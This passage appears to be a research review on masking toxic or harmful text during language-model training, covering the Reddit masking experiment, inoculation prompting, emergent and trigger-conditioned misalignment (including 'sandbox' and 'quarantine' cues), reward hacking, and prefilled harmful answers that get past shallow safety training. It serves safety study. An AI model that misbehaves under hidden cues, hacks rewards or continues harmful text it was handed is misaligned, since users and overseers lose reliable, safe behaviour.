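| Fine-tuned on safe and neutral replies | 18.2% | 9.0% |

The model became less offensive but agreed with offensive comments more often, until the researchers also selected for a neutral stance. The rise in agreement is weak evidence because it amounts to only 23 replies, counted by an imperfect classifier. But it fits the idea that a label designed to find offensive text can miss replies that agree with offensive comments.

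### How Rathi and Radford labelled tokens

Rathi and Radford describe a five-step pipeline for labelling medical text. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any one token. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, such as drug research.

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged which descriptions were medical. After they removed features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
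2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of the 600 features were unusually active on it, at least four standard deviations above their average.
3. They spread the labels outward. A token next to a medical one also became medical if at least one of the 600 features was active on it at all. They repeated this until no more labels changed.
4. They applied these rules to 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages.
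5. They trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels, because running the 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would cost too much.

The classifier joins two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one from right to left. At each token it combines their internal states to make a single yes-or-no decision. Rathi and Radford chose this design because a word like "virus" may be about medicine or computers, depending on the text around it. The final version, with 224 million parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.894 on test documents from the web. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812.

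If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.894 would mean the classifier misses about one medical token in ten. That is an average over all medical tokens, measured against the sparse autoencoder's labels, which the researchers call noisy. It doesn't measure how many tokens the classifier misses just after a masked span.

The spreading rule probably helps there, since it extends a label from "catheter" to neighbouring tokens. But it stops at the first token on which none of the chosen features is active. In the café thread, a similar rule for abuse might cover the rest of an insulting sentence and then stop at "Exactly". It would continue only if a feature for abuse were still active on that token.

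Rathi and Radford also tested how much labelling errors matter by flipping a random share of the classifier's labels, which were about 89% accurate, before training models of up to 521 million parameters. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Filtering became much less effective with even a small increase in a low error rate, but further increases had less and less effect. Improving an already good labeller can therefore still make filtering much more effective.

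Another remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it flags more tokens. This raises recall but also masks more harmless text. With enough training compute, more aggressive filtering came closer to producing models that were weak at medicine and strong elsewhere, although it also made them somewhat worse at everything. Classifiers trained on less precise labels, which covered whole sentences or documents, were only slightly worse as filters. This is encouraging for filtering abuse, because human judgements of abuse usually cover a whole comment.

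The researchers also point out that their classifier learned to find tokens that contain medical knowledge, but they want to remove the tokens that improve medical *ability*. Some influential tokens may contain no medical knowledge, so the classifier can miss them. Their results suggest that using knowledge as a substitute for ability works well for medicine. A similar substitution seems riskier for harmful continuations like the reply about the brother, which contain no abuse of their own.

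### How often abuse continues

The more often one harmful comment follows another, the more chances a labeller has to miss one that comes right after a masked comment. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, studied 17.2 million pairs of tweets and replies from conversations about news outlets and candidates in the 2018 US elections. They used Perspective to decide which tweets and replies were toxic.

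| Conversations about | Toxic replies to toxic tweets | Toxic replies to other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 30% | 18% |
| Election candidates | 27% | 16% |

Yue and Vance found a stronger link in news comments with human labels. Across 980,520 replies, those to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as those to other comments. Some subjects attract more abuse than others, and differences between articles accounted for 36% of the association, measured on a logarithmic scale.

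In a subset of 9,903 replies, the ratio was 2.48 when raters read each comment alone and 3.36 when they could also see its parent. Labelling without context may therefore miss some of the persistence. But the raters with context also called far fewer replies toxic (1.2%, compared with 7.2%), and the ratio tends to rise when the standard for toxicity is stricter.

The ratio varies between sites. In a set of Reddit conversations that researchers had labelled for hate speech, it was only 1.14. On Gab, a social network, it was 0.69, so hate speech was *less* likely after hate speech than after other posts. The people who collected these conversations searched for hateful keywords, so the conversations may not be typical even of those sites.

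Agreement carries over into replies more strongly than open toxicity does. In Baheti and colleagues' threads, 42% of Reddit users' replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to harmless ones. The researchers suggest that people who disagree with an offensive comment often don't reply. The first reply may also influence the replies that follow. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) found that conversations tended to be more toxic overall when the first reply to a toxic tweet was also toxic.

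All of these figures compare one comment with the next, but many labellers mask one sentence at a time. Harm probably persists more strongly between sentences in a comment than between comments, because the same person is still writing on the same subject.

### Why clustered misses matter more

Two labellers can miss the same amount of harmful text and still teach very different behaviour. Suppose a corpus contains a million sentences, of which 5,000 come straight after a masked insult. Of those 5,000, 2,000 are harmful and 3,000 are harmless. The other 995,000 sentences include 8,000 harmful ones. Both labellers catch 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful sentences and never mask a harmless one, but their 1,000 misses fall in different places. The idealised model from the previous section would learn these rates:

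| Misses after masked insults | Misses elsewhere | Rate of harm after an insult | Rate of harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 6% | 0.08% |
| 800 | 200 | 21% | 0.02% |

Overall recall is 90% in both cases, but with clustered misses the model is more than three times as likely to continue an insult and only a quarter as likely to write something harmful after ordinary text. A developer who tested the two models only with neutral prompts would wrongly choose the one with clustered misses.

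Rathi and Radford's noise experiment resembles the first row because they flipped labels at random. A real labeller's mistakes, however, follow patterns in the text. If it is bad at recognising agreement, its misses will be concentrated where people agree, and much of the agreement that matters here comes straight after abuse. Their results may therefore understate the harm from the same number of errors in a real forum.

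### Rebuttals and changes of subject

The text after an insult also contains many harmless examples. In Saveski and colleagues' data, at least 70% of the replies to toxic tweets were not toxic. Some replies defend the target, some are from moderators asking people to stay on topic, and many are about something else.

Most of these replies seem to avoid the insult rather than oppose it. Baheti and colleagues' stance classifier rated 75% of Reddit users' replies in 500 offensive threads as neutral and 21% as agreeing, which leaves about 4% as disagreeing. The classifier tends to overestimate neutral replies, but disagreement was also rare in their larger collection. From five million threads, they gathered about 75,000 clear examples of agreement and about 10,000 of disagreement. Training data drawn from such threads would therefore contain many replies that change the subject and few that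 rebut the insult.

A labeller may also mask the rebuttals. Someone who objects to an insult often addresses the person who wrote it, as in "You don't know what kind of day he was having", and Yue and Vance found that language models tend to mistake such direct address for toxicity. Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of non-toxic comments with no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A line in the prompt explaining that addressing someone is not toxic in itself didn't solve the problem.

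These mistakes reduce the benefit of masking the harmful replies that the labeller catches. If the labeller masked 69% of the harmful replies and no harmless ones, the odds of a harmful continuation would fall by 69%. If it also masked 36% of the harmless replies, which is Haiku's error rate on some early replies in exchanges where both people say "you", the odds would fall by only about half.

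## What happened when models were trained on masked toxic text?

Wang and colleagues trained a language model on toxic forum posts with and without a loss mask. The masked model became better at recognising abuse and wrote significantly less of it than the one trained without the mask. One comparison in their experiment comes close to testing learned continuation, although they designed it for another purpose.

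### The Reddit experiment

Wang and colleagues started from OLMo 1B, an open model with one billion parameters. It was trained on Dolma, a text collection whose developers had already filtered it for toxicity, so its training data contained little abuse. Wang and colleagues took a saved copy of the model from shortly before the end of pretraining and repeated the last 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens, with the original settings. In *llm-decouple*, the experiment's code repository, ryanyxw gives these as steps 737,000 to 738,020, or the last 0.14% of pretraining.

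In the repeated steps, the researchers replaced some Dolma documents at random with Reddit posts and comments from 2023 that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. These came to about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the text. A small classifier scored each sentence's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers divided the Reddit text into three groups by score. They handled the groups differently for each model.

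| Model | Score below 0.0001 (97 million tokens) | Score 0.0001 to 0.99 (81 million tokens) | Score above 0.99 (34 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | left out | left out | left out |
| Low-risk baseline | normal loss | left out | left out |
| Toxic baseline | normal loss | normal loss | normal loss |
| Masked model | normal loss | masked | masked |
| Unlikelihood model | normal loss | normal loss | unlikelihood loss |

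The control is the original OLMo 1B, which finished its training on Dolma alone. The researchers trained each of the other models three times, with a different selection of Reddit text and a different order each time.

The unlikelihood loss on a token is $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss rises with $p$, from about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 to about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9, so training lowers the probability, and pushes hardest when $p$ is high. As with masking, the model can still read the token as context. The researchers used this loss only on the most toxic group, because penalising the middle group as well slightly damaged the model. The middle group contains many ordinary sentences, and penalising a sentence by mistake does more harm than masking it by mistake.

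To measure generation, Wang and colleagues had each model complete 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and scored the completions with Perspective.

To measure recognition, they used CivilComments, a public set of comments with toxicity ratings. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the hidden states in each model's last layer for 8,000 comments and tested it on 2,000 others. Half the comments in each set were toxic. The score was the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. They averaged the scores of three probes for each model.

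### Less toxic text and better recognition

The toxic baseline wrote significantly more toxic text than any other model. The control wrote the least of it but was the worst at recognising toxicity. The low-risk baseline was no better at recognition, so extra training on harmless Reddit sentences didn't help. The masked and unlikelihood models both recognised toxicity better than the toxic baseline, and no other model beat either of them on both measures.

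The recognition result is good evidence that following tokens carry a training signal about masked text. The later text was the masked model's only way to learn from the toxic sentences the classifier had caught, yet the model's hidden states separated toxic comments from civil ones better than the low-risk baseline's did. However, a better probe score doesn't show what the model would write after an insult.

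The researchers also measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Unseen Dolma text | Unseen harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|
| Control | not applicable | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| Masked model | 10.82 | 17.14 |
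| Unlikelihood model | 10.83 | 17.91 |

The control has no Dolma figure because it had trained on the test documents, which were the ones that Reddit text replaced in the other models' training data. None of the methods made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The unlikelihood model, but not the masked model, was about 4% worse than the low-risk baseline on harmless Reddit text, perhaps because the penalty pushed it away from Reddit's style in general.

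Wang and colleagues then turned each model into an assistant with a short round of fine-tuning on 150,000 instruction examples. Recognition improved in every model, and the masked and unlikelihood models still had the best combinations of low toxicity and good recognition.

### The same harmless sentences with and without the abuse

The low-risk baseline is a better comparison than the toxic baseline for testing whether the masked model learned to continue harmful text. The toxic baseline was trained directly on abuse, so the masked model could learn some harmful continuation and still look much safer. ryanyxw explains that the low-risk baseline's training text contained the same Reddit documents with the toxic spans cut out. Both it and the masked model were therefore trained to predict the same harmless-looking Reddit sentences, but only the masked model had the toxic sentences between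 them in its input.

In the earlier café thread, the masked model would train on "Exactly, and his brother is just the same" with both insults in its context, so it can learn to agree with abuse. The low-risk baseline would train on the same sentence directly after the complaint about cold soup, which can teach it only to agree with a complaint. Both models would train on any toxic sentence that the classifier missed, so those misses can't easily explain a difference between them.

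The difference in toxicity between the two models' generated text is therefore the nearest existing test of learned continuation. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method improved recognition without making models write more toxic text, but they plot the toxicity scores without discussing how these two models compared. Their claim about the best combination of scores doesn't show which of the two wrote more toxic text either. The masked model was better at recognition, so it could have offered the best trade-off even if its text was slightly more toxic than the low-risk baseline's.

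The masked model's toxicity stayed far below the toxic baseline's, so a large overall effect seems unlikely. A smaller effect, or one limited to toxic prompts, could have gone undetected for several reasons.

The average covers all 2,000 prompts, but a model that learned to continue toxic text should score higher mainly after toxic prompts. If a fifth of the prompts were toxic and the average score after those prompts rose by 0.05, the overall average would rise by only 0.01.

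Greedy decoding can also hide the effect. A model that has learned to continue an insult harmfully 19% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, may never do so under greedy decoding because harmless continuations remain more likely. Sampling many completions would reveal the effect. If each completion had a 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of 25 independent samples would be harmful about 93% of the time.

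Perspective may also miss polite agreement with an insult if it scores each completion without the prompt.

The comparison also measures only a net effect, because the text after a masked span sometimes rebuts the abuse or changes the subject. The masked model could even have become less toxic after insults than the low-risk baseline, which never saw the masked insults. Equal scores could therefore mean either that the model learned nothing about replying to abuse from reading it, or that what it learned from harmful and harmless replies cancelled out.

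### A very low threshold

The masked model's loss included only Reddit sentences that the classifier rated almost certainly harmless, with a toxicity score below 0.0001. The mask covered 115 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens (54%), but only 34 million scored above 0.99, so many of the masked sentences were probably harmless.

The low threshold may have removed most harmful continuations, along with much else. Although the classifier read each sentence alone, a threshold this low can flag a reply with even faintly hostile wording. The harmful continuations that remained would contain only innocuous words, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many there were.

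Suppose, using invented figures, that the mask caught 95% of the harmful sentences after insults and 40% of the harmless ones. By the formula for an idealised model, the odds of a harmful continuation would fall by a factor of 12. In a forum where 70% of the sentences after insults are harmful, the model would learn to follow an insult with a harmful sentence 16% of the time. With a more ordinary threshold that caught 60% of the harmful sentences and 5% of the harmless ones, the rate would be about 50%. This example shows why a reassuring result at a threshold of 0.0001 doesn't carry over to a developer who masks only sentences that are probably toxic.

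The unlikelihood model's results hint at what a higher threshold might do. It trained normally on the middle group, so its targets included many doubtful sentences that followed extremely toxic ones. If learned continuation were very strong, it should have worsened this model's results, yet the model still had one of the best combinations of toxicity and recognition. But the unlikelihood loss also made toxic words less likely, which could have hidden the effect. Comparing a masked model at a threshold of 0.99 with a baseline trained on the same sentences, but with the toxic ones between them removed, would give a clearer answer.

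### More masked text, slightly more toxicity

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. They trained on only 1 billion tokens, so the toxic text made up 2% to 32% of the total. ryanyxw adds that they first filtered the Dolma text more strictly and started from an earlier saved copy of OLMo, at step 735,000.

As the amount of toxic text grew, both the toxic baseline and the masked model became steadily better at recognising toxicity. Both also wrote more toxic text, but the increase was much smaller for the masked model. The unlikelihood model did well with small amounts of toxic text, but the masked model did better with large amounts.

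Learned continuation could explain the masked model's small increase. When the data contains more masked insults, the model also trains on more sentences that follow insults, and some of those sentences agree with them. But there are at least three other explanations.

The classifier also misses some toxic sentences unrelated to any earlier insult. If it misses a constant share, 16 times as much toxic text contains 16 times as many missed sentences, and the model trains on all of them. This would make the model more likely to *start* toxic text, even if it learned nothing from the masked sentences.

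Another possibility is a change in style. As Reddit text replaced Dolma text, the model trained on more informal and argumentative writing. Perspective may score that style as more toxic, even in sentences that the classifier labeled harmless.

Finally, the researchers trained only one model for each method and amount, so part of a small increase could be chance.

A low-risk baseline at every amount would help separate these explanations. Sentences the classifier missed and the change of style would raise the baseline's toxicity about as much as the masked model's, whereas learned continuation would raise only the masked model's. In their discussion of this experiment, Wang and colleagues instead compare the masked model with the toxic baseline. The increase is therefore weak evidence for learned continuation, because the missed sentences and the change of style would probably have caused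 some increase anyway.

### Facts about authors the model may not name

Wang and colleagues also tested masking on harmless text, where the effect of the tokens after the mask is much easier to see. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so no model could have already learned about them. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone, masking the authors' names and training normally on the rest. In one answer, the name Roshni Rahman is followed by the fact that she is best known for chick lit. They wanted the model to learn facts about an author but not write the name, as a stand-in for learning about copyrighted material without reproducing it.

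They then asked the models the questions, which did contain the names. GPT-4o judged the answers. Each figure for a fine-tuned model is an average over three runs.

| Model | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers | Answers with some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B without fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training, names included | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
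| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The masked model kept about 70% of the improvement in fully correct answers that direct training produced. It had learned facts from the text after each masked name and could produce them when a user supplied the name. A model can learn from the text after a masked insult in the same way, so an insult in the prompt might bring out the kind of reply that followed insults in training.

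The masked model almost never repeated the names, even though the questions contained them. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it began "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit". The untrained model copied names far more often, so training with the names masked made the model less likely to produce them, rather than only failing to teach it to. This fits the idealised formula, in which the openings that remain in the loss, such as "She", gain the probability that the masked openings had. A model trained on masked abuse might similarly avoid repeating an insult while still agreeing with it.

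The experiment tested the mechanism under easy conditions. The researchers masked the names with perfect labels, each author had specific facts to learn, and the model was trained on the answers three times. Replies to insults vary much more. The researchers also didn't train a model on the answers with the names deleted, which would be the counterpart of the low-risk baseline. Such a model might answer some questions from their other words, so the masked names may not account for the whole improvement. However, when a question asks only which books a given author wrote, the name is the only clue to the right answer.

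Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a few repetitions can be enough to teach a specific link of this kind. In one run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they extracted many of the secret codes that appeared only four times in the fine-tuning data. Codes that appeared twice also had a measurable effect on the model, but this effect disappeared when the researchers changed the run so that every code appeared only twice. What a model learns from a rare continuation therefore depends partly on the other examples in the fine-tuning data.

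### Related experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the Reddit experiment, and no published experiment tests learned continuation of toxic text on its own. In the closest independent work, *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) penalised toxic tokens during pretraining. They trained models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four passes through 1 billion tokens of web text.

The researchers chose the tokens with influence functions, which estimate how training on a piece of text changes the probability of a given output. A token scored highly if training on it made toxic completions more likely and harmless ones less likely. They penalised at most 2% of all tokens, and their models were up to ten times less toxic than normally trained ones.

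This way of labelling could help with harmful continuations, because it scores a token by its effect on what the model learns rather than by how hostile it sounds. If training on "Exactly, and his brother is just the same" makes toxic completions more likely, that sentence could score highly even though it contains no abusive words. Coalson and colleagues also found that their method worked substantially better when they penalised the tokens next to each selected one. This fits the idea that harm spreads into neighbouring text, but they penalised tokens before the selected one as well as after it.

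They argue that removing toxic text is not enough, because models may still learn from what remains. Their evidence is a test in which they deleted the training examples with the highest influence scores and retrained a small model. Deleting up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%, and deleting half lowered it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. However, they used a cruder influence score in this test than in their final method, so poor selection could explain much of the failure, and the test provides little evidence about masking well-chosen tokens.

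*TAME* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for masking, in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, here flawed medical advice, starts to behave badly on other subjects. The researchers scored how much each token in the responses contributed to this behaviour and masked the small share with the highest scores. Emergent misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model. In the Llama model, the masked tokens mostly expressed unwarranted confidence, played down risks or made sweeping claims.

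The model was still trained to predict the rest of the flawed advice, with the masked tokens in its context. So training on text that follows masked harmful tokens doesn't always preserve the harmful behaviour. But the experiment measured the model's general behaviour, not whether it would continue bad advice that a user had already begun.

Rathi and Radford made a comparison in medicine similar to the one between the masked model and the low-risk baseline. Some of their models read medical text under a loss mask, while others saw placeholders instead, and all trained on the same remaining text. When the researchers later fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical articles, the placeholder models needed about four times as much text as the masked models to catch up with an unfiltered model. Reading the masked text had evidently helped the masked models learn medicine later.

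They also noticed that their filtered models used medical words when a question contained them, but almost always incorrectly. That counts as success for medicine, where the danger lies in correct information. But abuse doesn't require expertise, so a model can continue an insult if it picks up just the subject and tone.

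## Does the model become more harmful in general, or only after harmful text?

A model that has learned harmful continuations might produce them only when its context already contains something harmful, or it might also become more harmful after neutral prompts. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that bad behaviour appears mostly in the context where the model learned it, provided the rest of the training data is harmless. But it can also appear in other contexts, and harmful text is common enough in real use that the problem can be serious even if it occurs only after such text.

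### What each possibility predicts

In the idealised model described earlier, training on the text that follows insults changes only what the model writes after insults. A real model shares its parameters across contexts, so learning to agree with an insult could also change how it answers an unrelated question, such as one about soup.

One could compare Wang and colleagues' masked model with their low-risk baseline, testing harmful and neutral prompts separately. If the masked model is more harmful in general, it should write more harmful text than the baseline after both kinds of prompt. If the effect is limited to harmful contexts, it should do so only after harmful prompts.

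Which outcome is worse depends on how people use the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of conversations contain harmful text, and that learning to continue such text raises the rate of harmful replies in those conversations from 10% to 30%. This adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. If the behaviour also spread to the other 98% of conversations and raised the rate there by one point, it would add about another point overall. But in a tool for forum moderators, where half the conversations might contain abuse, the same increase after harmful text would add 10 points even if the behaviour didn't spread.

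### Why the behaviour may stay tied to its context

Inoculation prompting, a fine-tuning method two groups developed independently in 2025, provides the most direct evidence that a model can learn harmful behaviour without becoming more harmful in general. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

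Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. This fits how the loss works, since a token to which the model already assigns a high probability produces only a small gradient.

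An insult may do the same for a hostile reply. A pretrained model already expects some hostility after an insult, so training on the reply should change the model less than training on it after neutral text. In the café thread, the two insults explain the remark about the brother. If a developer cuts them out, the model learns any hostility in that remark as a response to an ordinary complaint. Masking the insults could therefore make a model *less* harmful after neutral prompts than cutting them out would. Tan and colleagues mention a related case study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Removing the explanatory context from the training data made the behaviour more common.

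The nearest experiment on toxic text is in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their views, each paired with a toxic but persuasive reply. During training, they added an instruction to write a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five instructions they tried led to less harassing replies in later use than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction. Instructions that drew more harassment from the model before training also tended to limit it more in later use (a correlation of 0.69). If this holds for natural context, training on hostile replies that follow severe insults should leave the model less hostile in other contexts than training on hostile replies that follow mild ones.

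However, in preliminary experiments, the protection on the Reddit data seemed to weaken with more training steps. Pretraining lasts far longer, so the protection may be weaker there.

### Harmless examples make the difference clearer

The contrast between examples with and without a cue also matters. Training a model on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues tried adding a meaningless string to every insecure-code example as a cue, but this didn't prevent the misalignment. In another dataset, half the examples had both the string and insecure code, while the other half had neither. A model trained on this mixture misbehaved only when the string was present.

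Pretraining data mixes a few harmful threads with a great deal of ordinary text. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied several similar mixtures. In one, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea or fishing, the model gave misaligned answers to three of them between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time.

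They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In these tests, they used a second prompt to tell the model to format its answer as Python code.

| Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers in code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

These figures are for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern at higher rates. A small share of harmless data kept the behaviour out of ordinary answers, but even a large share reduced it only slightly in the matching format. By analogy, a developer can't rely on toxic threads being a small part of a corpus to prevent harmful continuations. The low share would mainly protect replies to neutral prompts.

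The misaligned answers were also worse than anything in the training data, which contained only bad code. A behaviour that appears only under certain conditions can therefore still cover a wider range than the training data did. A model that learned mild agreement from forum replies might continue an insult with something more extreme than those replies.

These experiments started with models already trained to be helpful assistants, whereas a model in pretraining has no such default to return to. The results still support containment as the more likely outcome for masked text, but this difference makes that conclusion less certain than the percentages might suggest.

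### From tagged text to a masked marker

Researchers have also deliberately tied a model's behaviour to labels in its training text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) is the usual reference for doing this during pretraining, so that users can later prompt the model with the good label to get that kind of text. Li and colleagues tested a related method that labels training text as toxic or non-toxic. With the non-toxic label in the prompt, the model's toxicity fell from 41 to 19 out of 100 on ToxiGen, a test built around statements about minority groups. On RealToxicityPrompts it fell only from 31 to 30, so how well a label works depends heavily on the text that follows it.

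In September 2026, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* combined a label with a loss mask. The label was a new token that the model had never seen, so the researchers could decide what it meant. They worked with a 120-billion-parameter base model in four steps:

1. They midtrained it, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on about 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these, AI systems behave badly when the marker is present and normally when it is absent. They mixed in the same amount of ordinary pretraining text.
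2. They fine-tuned it on 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which contained the marker.
3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sports advice. The marker appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.
4. They tested it without the marker.

The marker was based on the word "quarantine", so the researchers also tested system prompts that told the model it was in a "quarantine", "simulation" or "sandbox" mode. None of these contained the marker itself.

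| Model and system prompt | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Without midtraining, plain prompt | 49% | 41% |
| With midtraining, plain prompt | 21% | 17% |
| With midtraining, "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| With midtraining, "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| With midtraining, "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

Midtraining more than halved both kinds of bad behaviour under the plain prompt. With the real marker in the prompt, both returned to about the level of the model without midtraining. The method had therefore made much of the behaviour depend on the marker rather than removing it, and related words could still trigger it. These words had almost no effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so midtraining alone had not taught the model to misbehave whenever a prompt mentioned a sandbox.

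### What masking the marker changed

During midtraining, the loss skipped every position where the model would have had to predict the marker but covered everything else, including the descriptions of bad behaviour. The researchers compared this model with one trained the same way but without the mask. The two behaved equally well before the risky-advice training. Afterwards, the masked model was markedly safer under the plain prompt and slightly more capable.

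The difference must have arisen in midtraining. The later stages computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, which never contained the marker, so the mask had nothing to remove there. The paper does not explain why the mask helped.

As in Kosireddy and Lucas's trigger experiment, the model responded to a token it had never learned to predict. The label experiment also suggests that harmful behavior can stay contained when training uses a mask. But it doesn't test masking harmful passages, because only the label was masked and the model trained normally on the harmful text.

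In some versions of the experiment, the risky advice in the fine-tuning data was in German, verse, Shakespearean English or capitals. The model carried these styles over to answers without the marker far more readily than the bad behaviour, perhaps because the midtraining documents had linked only bad behaviour to the marker. Training on forum text could have a similar effect. An insult explains a hostile reply but not the forum's blunt, informal tone, so the model might answer neutral prompts in that tone without being hostile.

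The containment was also hard to reproduce. The same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model, and adding more midtraining documents eventually made the results worse. The model gave risky advice 38% of the time with 1.8 billion tokens of these documents, compared with 26% in a matching run with 300 million. The researchers suspect that with so many examples the model learned the bad behaviour more firmly than the rule about when it applied. Inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, generally did as well or better.

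### An insult is a less precise cue

A marker has one fixed form, and the developer decides where it appears. Insults take many forms, so a model has to learn a category without clear boundaries. A developer can also block users from entering the marker, but cannot keep insults out of the text people paste into a chatbot.

The learned behaviour should also be tied less closely to insults than it was to the marker in the midtraining experiment. Every risky answer in that experiment came with the marker, but only some replies to insults are harmful, and the labeller misses some harmful sentences that follow civil text.

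An insult may be the better cue in one respect, because it already has a meaning. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction had to describe the behaviour to contain it, and the new marker needed 300 million tokens of documents to acquire a meaning.

That meaning also makes the boundary harder to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained models in which the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" became a cue for answering as Hitler. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could bring out the same persona, although the results varied widely between training runs. A rebuttal of an insult, or a moderator's request to stop name-calling, shares much of its language with abuse, so it might set off a learned continuation too. That would be a problem for a model meant to help moderators.

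### Harmful text is common in real use

People often give models harmful text for good reasons. A moderator pastes a comment and asks whether it breaks the rules. Someone who has received a cruel message asks for help with a reply. An assistant that searches the web may also retrieve a page of abuse without the user knowing, and one angry message can stay in the context for the rest of a long conversation. Most of these users want the model to discuss the text without agreeing with it.

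The harmful text can also come from the model itself. Once the model writes one harmful sentence, even after a neutral prompt, that sentence becomes context for the next. If the model continues harmfully with a fixed probability $c$ after each harmful sentence, the average run of harmful sentences has length $1/(1-c)$. In the earlier worked example, $c$ was about 19% with a labeller of 90% recall and about 58% with a labeller of 40% recall. The average runs would be 1.2 and 2.4 sentences, so the second model would write about twice as much each time it started writing harmful text. A test with neutral prompts and short answers would miss most of that difference.

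Safety training may not prevent this. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that its effect was concentrated at the start of an answer. They compared the probabilities that Llama-2 and Gemma chat models gave to harmful answers with those from the same models before safety training. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

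They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the beginning of a harmful answer and let it continue. Without this beginning, the model almost never complied with a harmful request. It produced harmful content 42% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time after 40 tokens. The opening can also make answers safer. The Llama-2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, but to only 16% when its answer began with "I cannot".

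Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful advice and then refuse. When a model instead learns from scores on its own answers, it soon starts nearly all of them with a refusal, so it gets little training in recovering from a bad start. Training on examples that do recover cut the 57% to under 5%. Ordinary safety training may therefore leave a tendency learned from the text after masked spans largely intact, because that tendency matters most once harmful text is already present.

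Those chat models are now old, and their rates don't tell us how current assistants behave. But Dubiński and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models in 2026. They took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers to plain questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for code format, the rate was very low, at 0.41%, but still about ten times higher than for plain questions. So more safety training does reduce conditional behaviour, but a model can pass tests on ordinary questions before that behaviour is gone.

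### Continuation without exposure

Some harmful continuations have causes other than training on the text after masked spans. For *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The resulting models had little knowledge of the subject and were resistant to learning it from up to 300 million tokens of further training. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the context, for instance through a search tool.

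Filtering whole documents removes both the harmful passage and the text after it, so these models could not have learned from either what to do with such a passage. They relied on a general ability to read a text and work with its contents, which also makes language models useful. No method of masking or filtering harmful text would remove that ability.

Any competent model would therefore show some of the harmfulness that a masked model shows after harmful text. The part learned from masked documents may be small for technical instructions, where most of the danger comes from information already in the context. It could be larger for abuse, because agreeing with an insult depends more on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge.

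### Whether exposure makes the problem easier to correct

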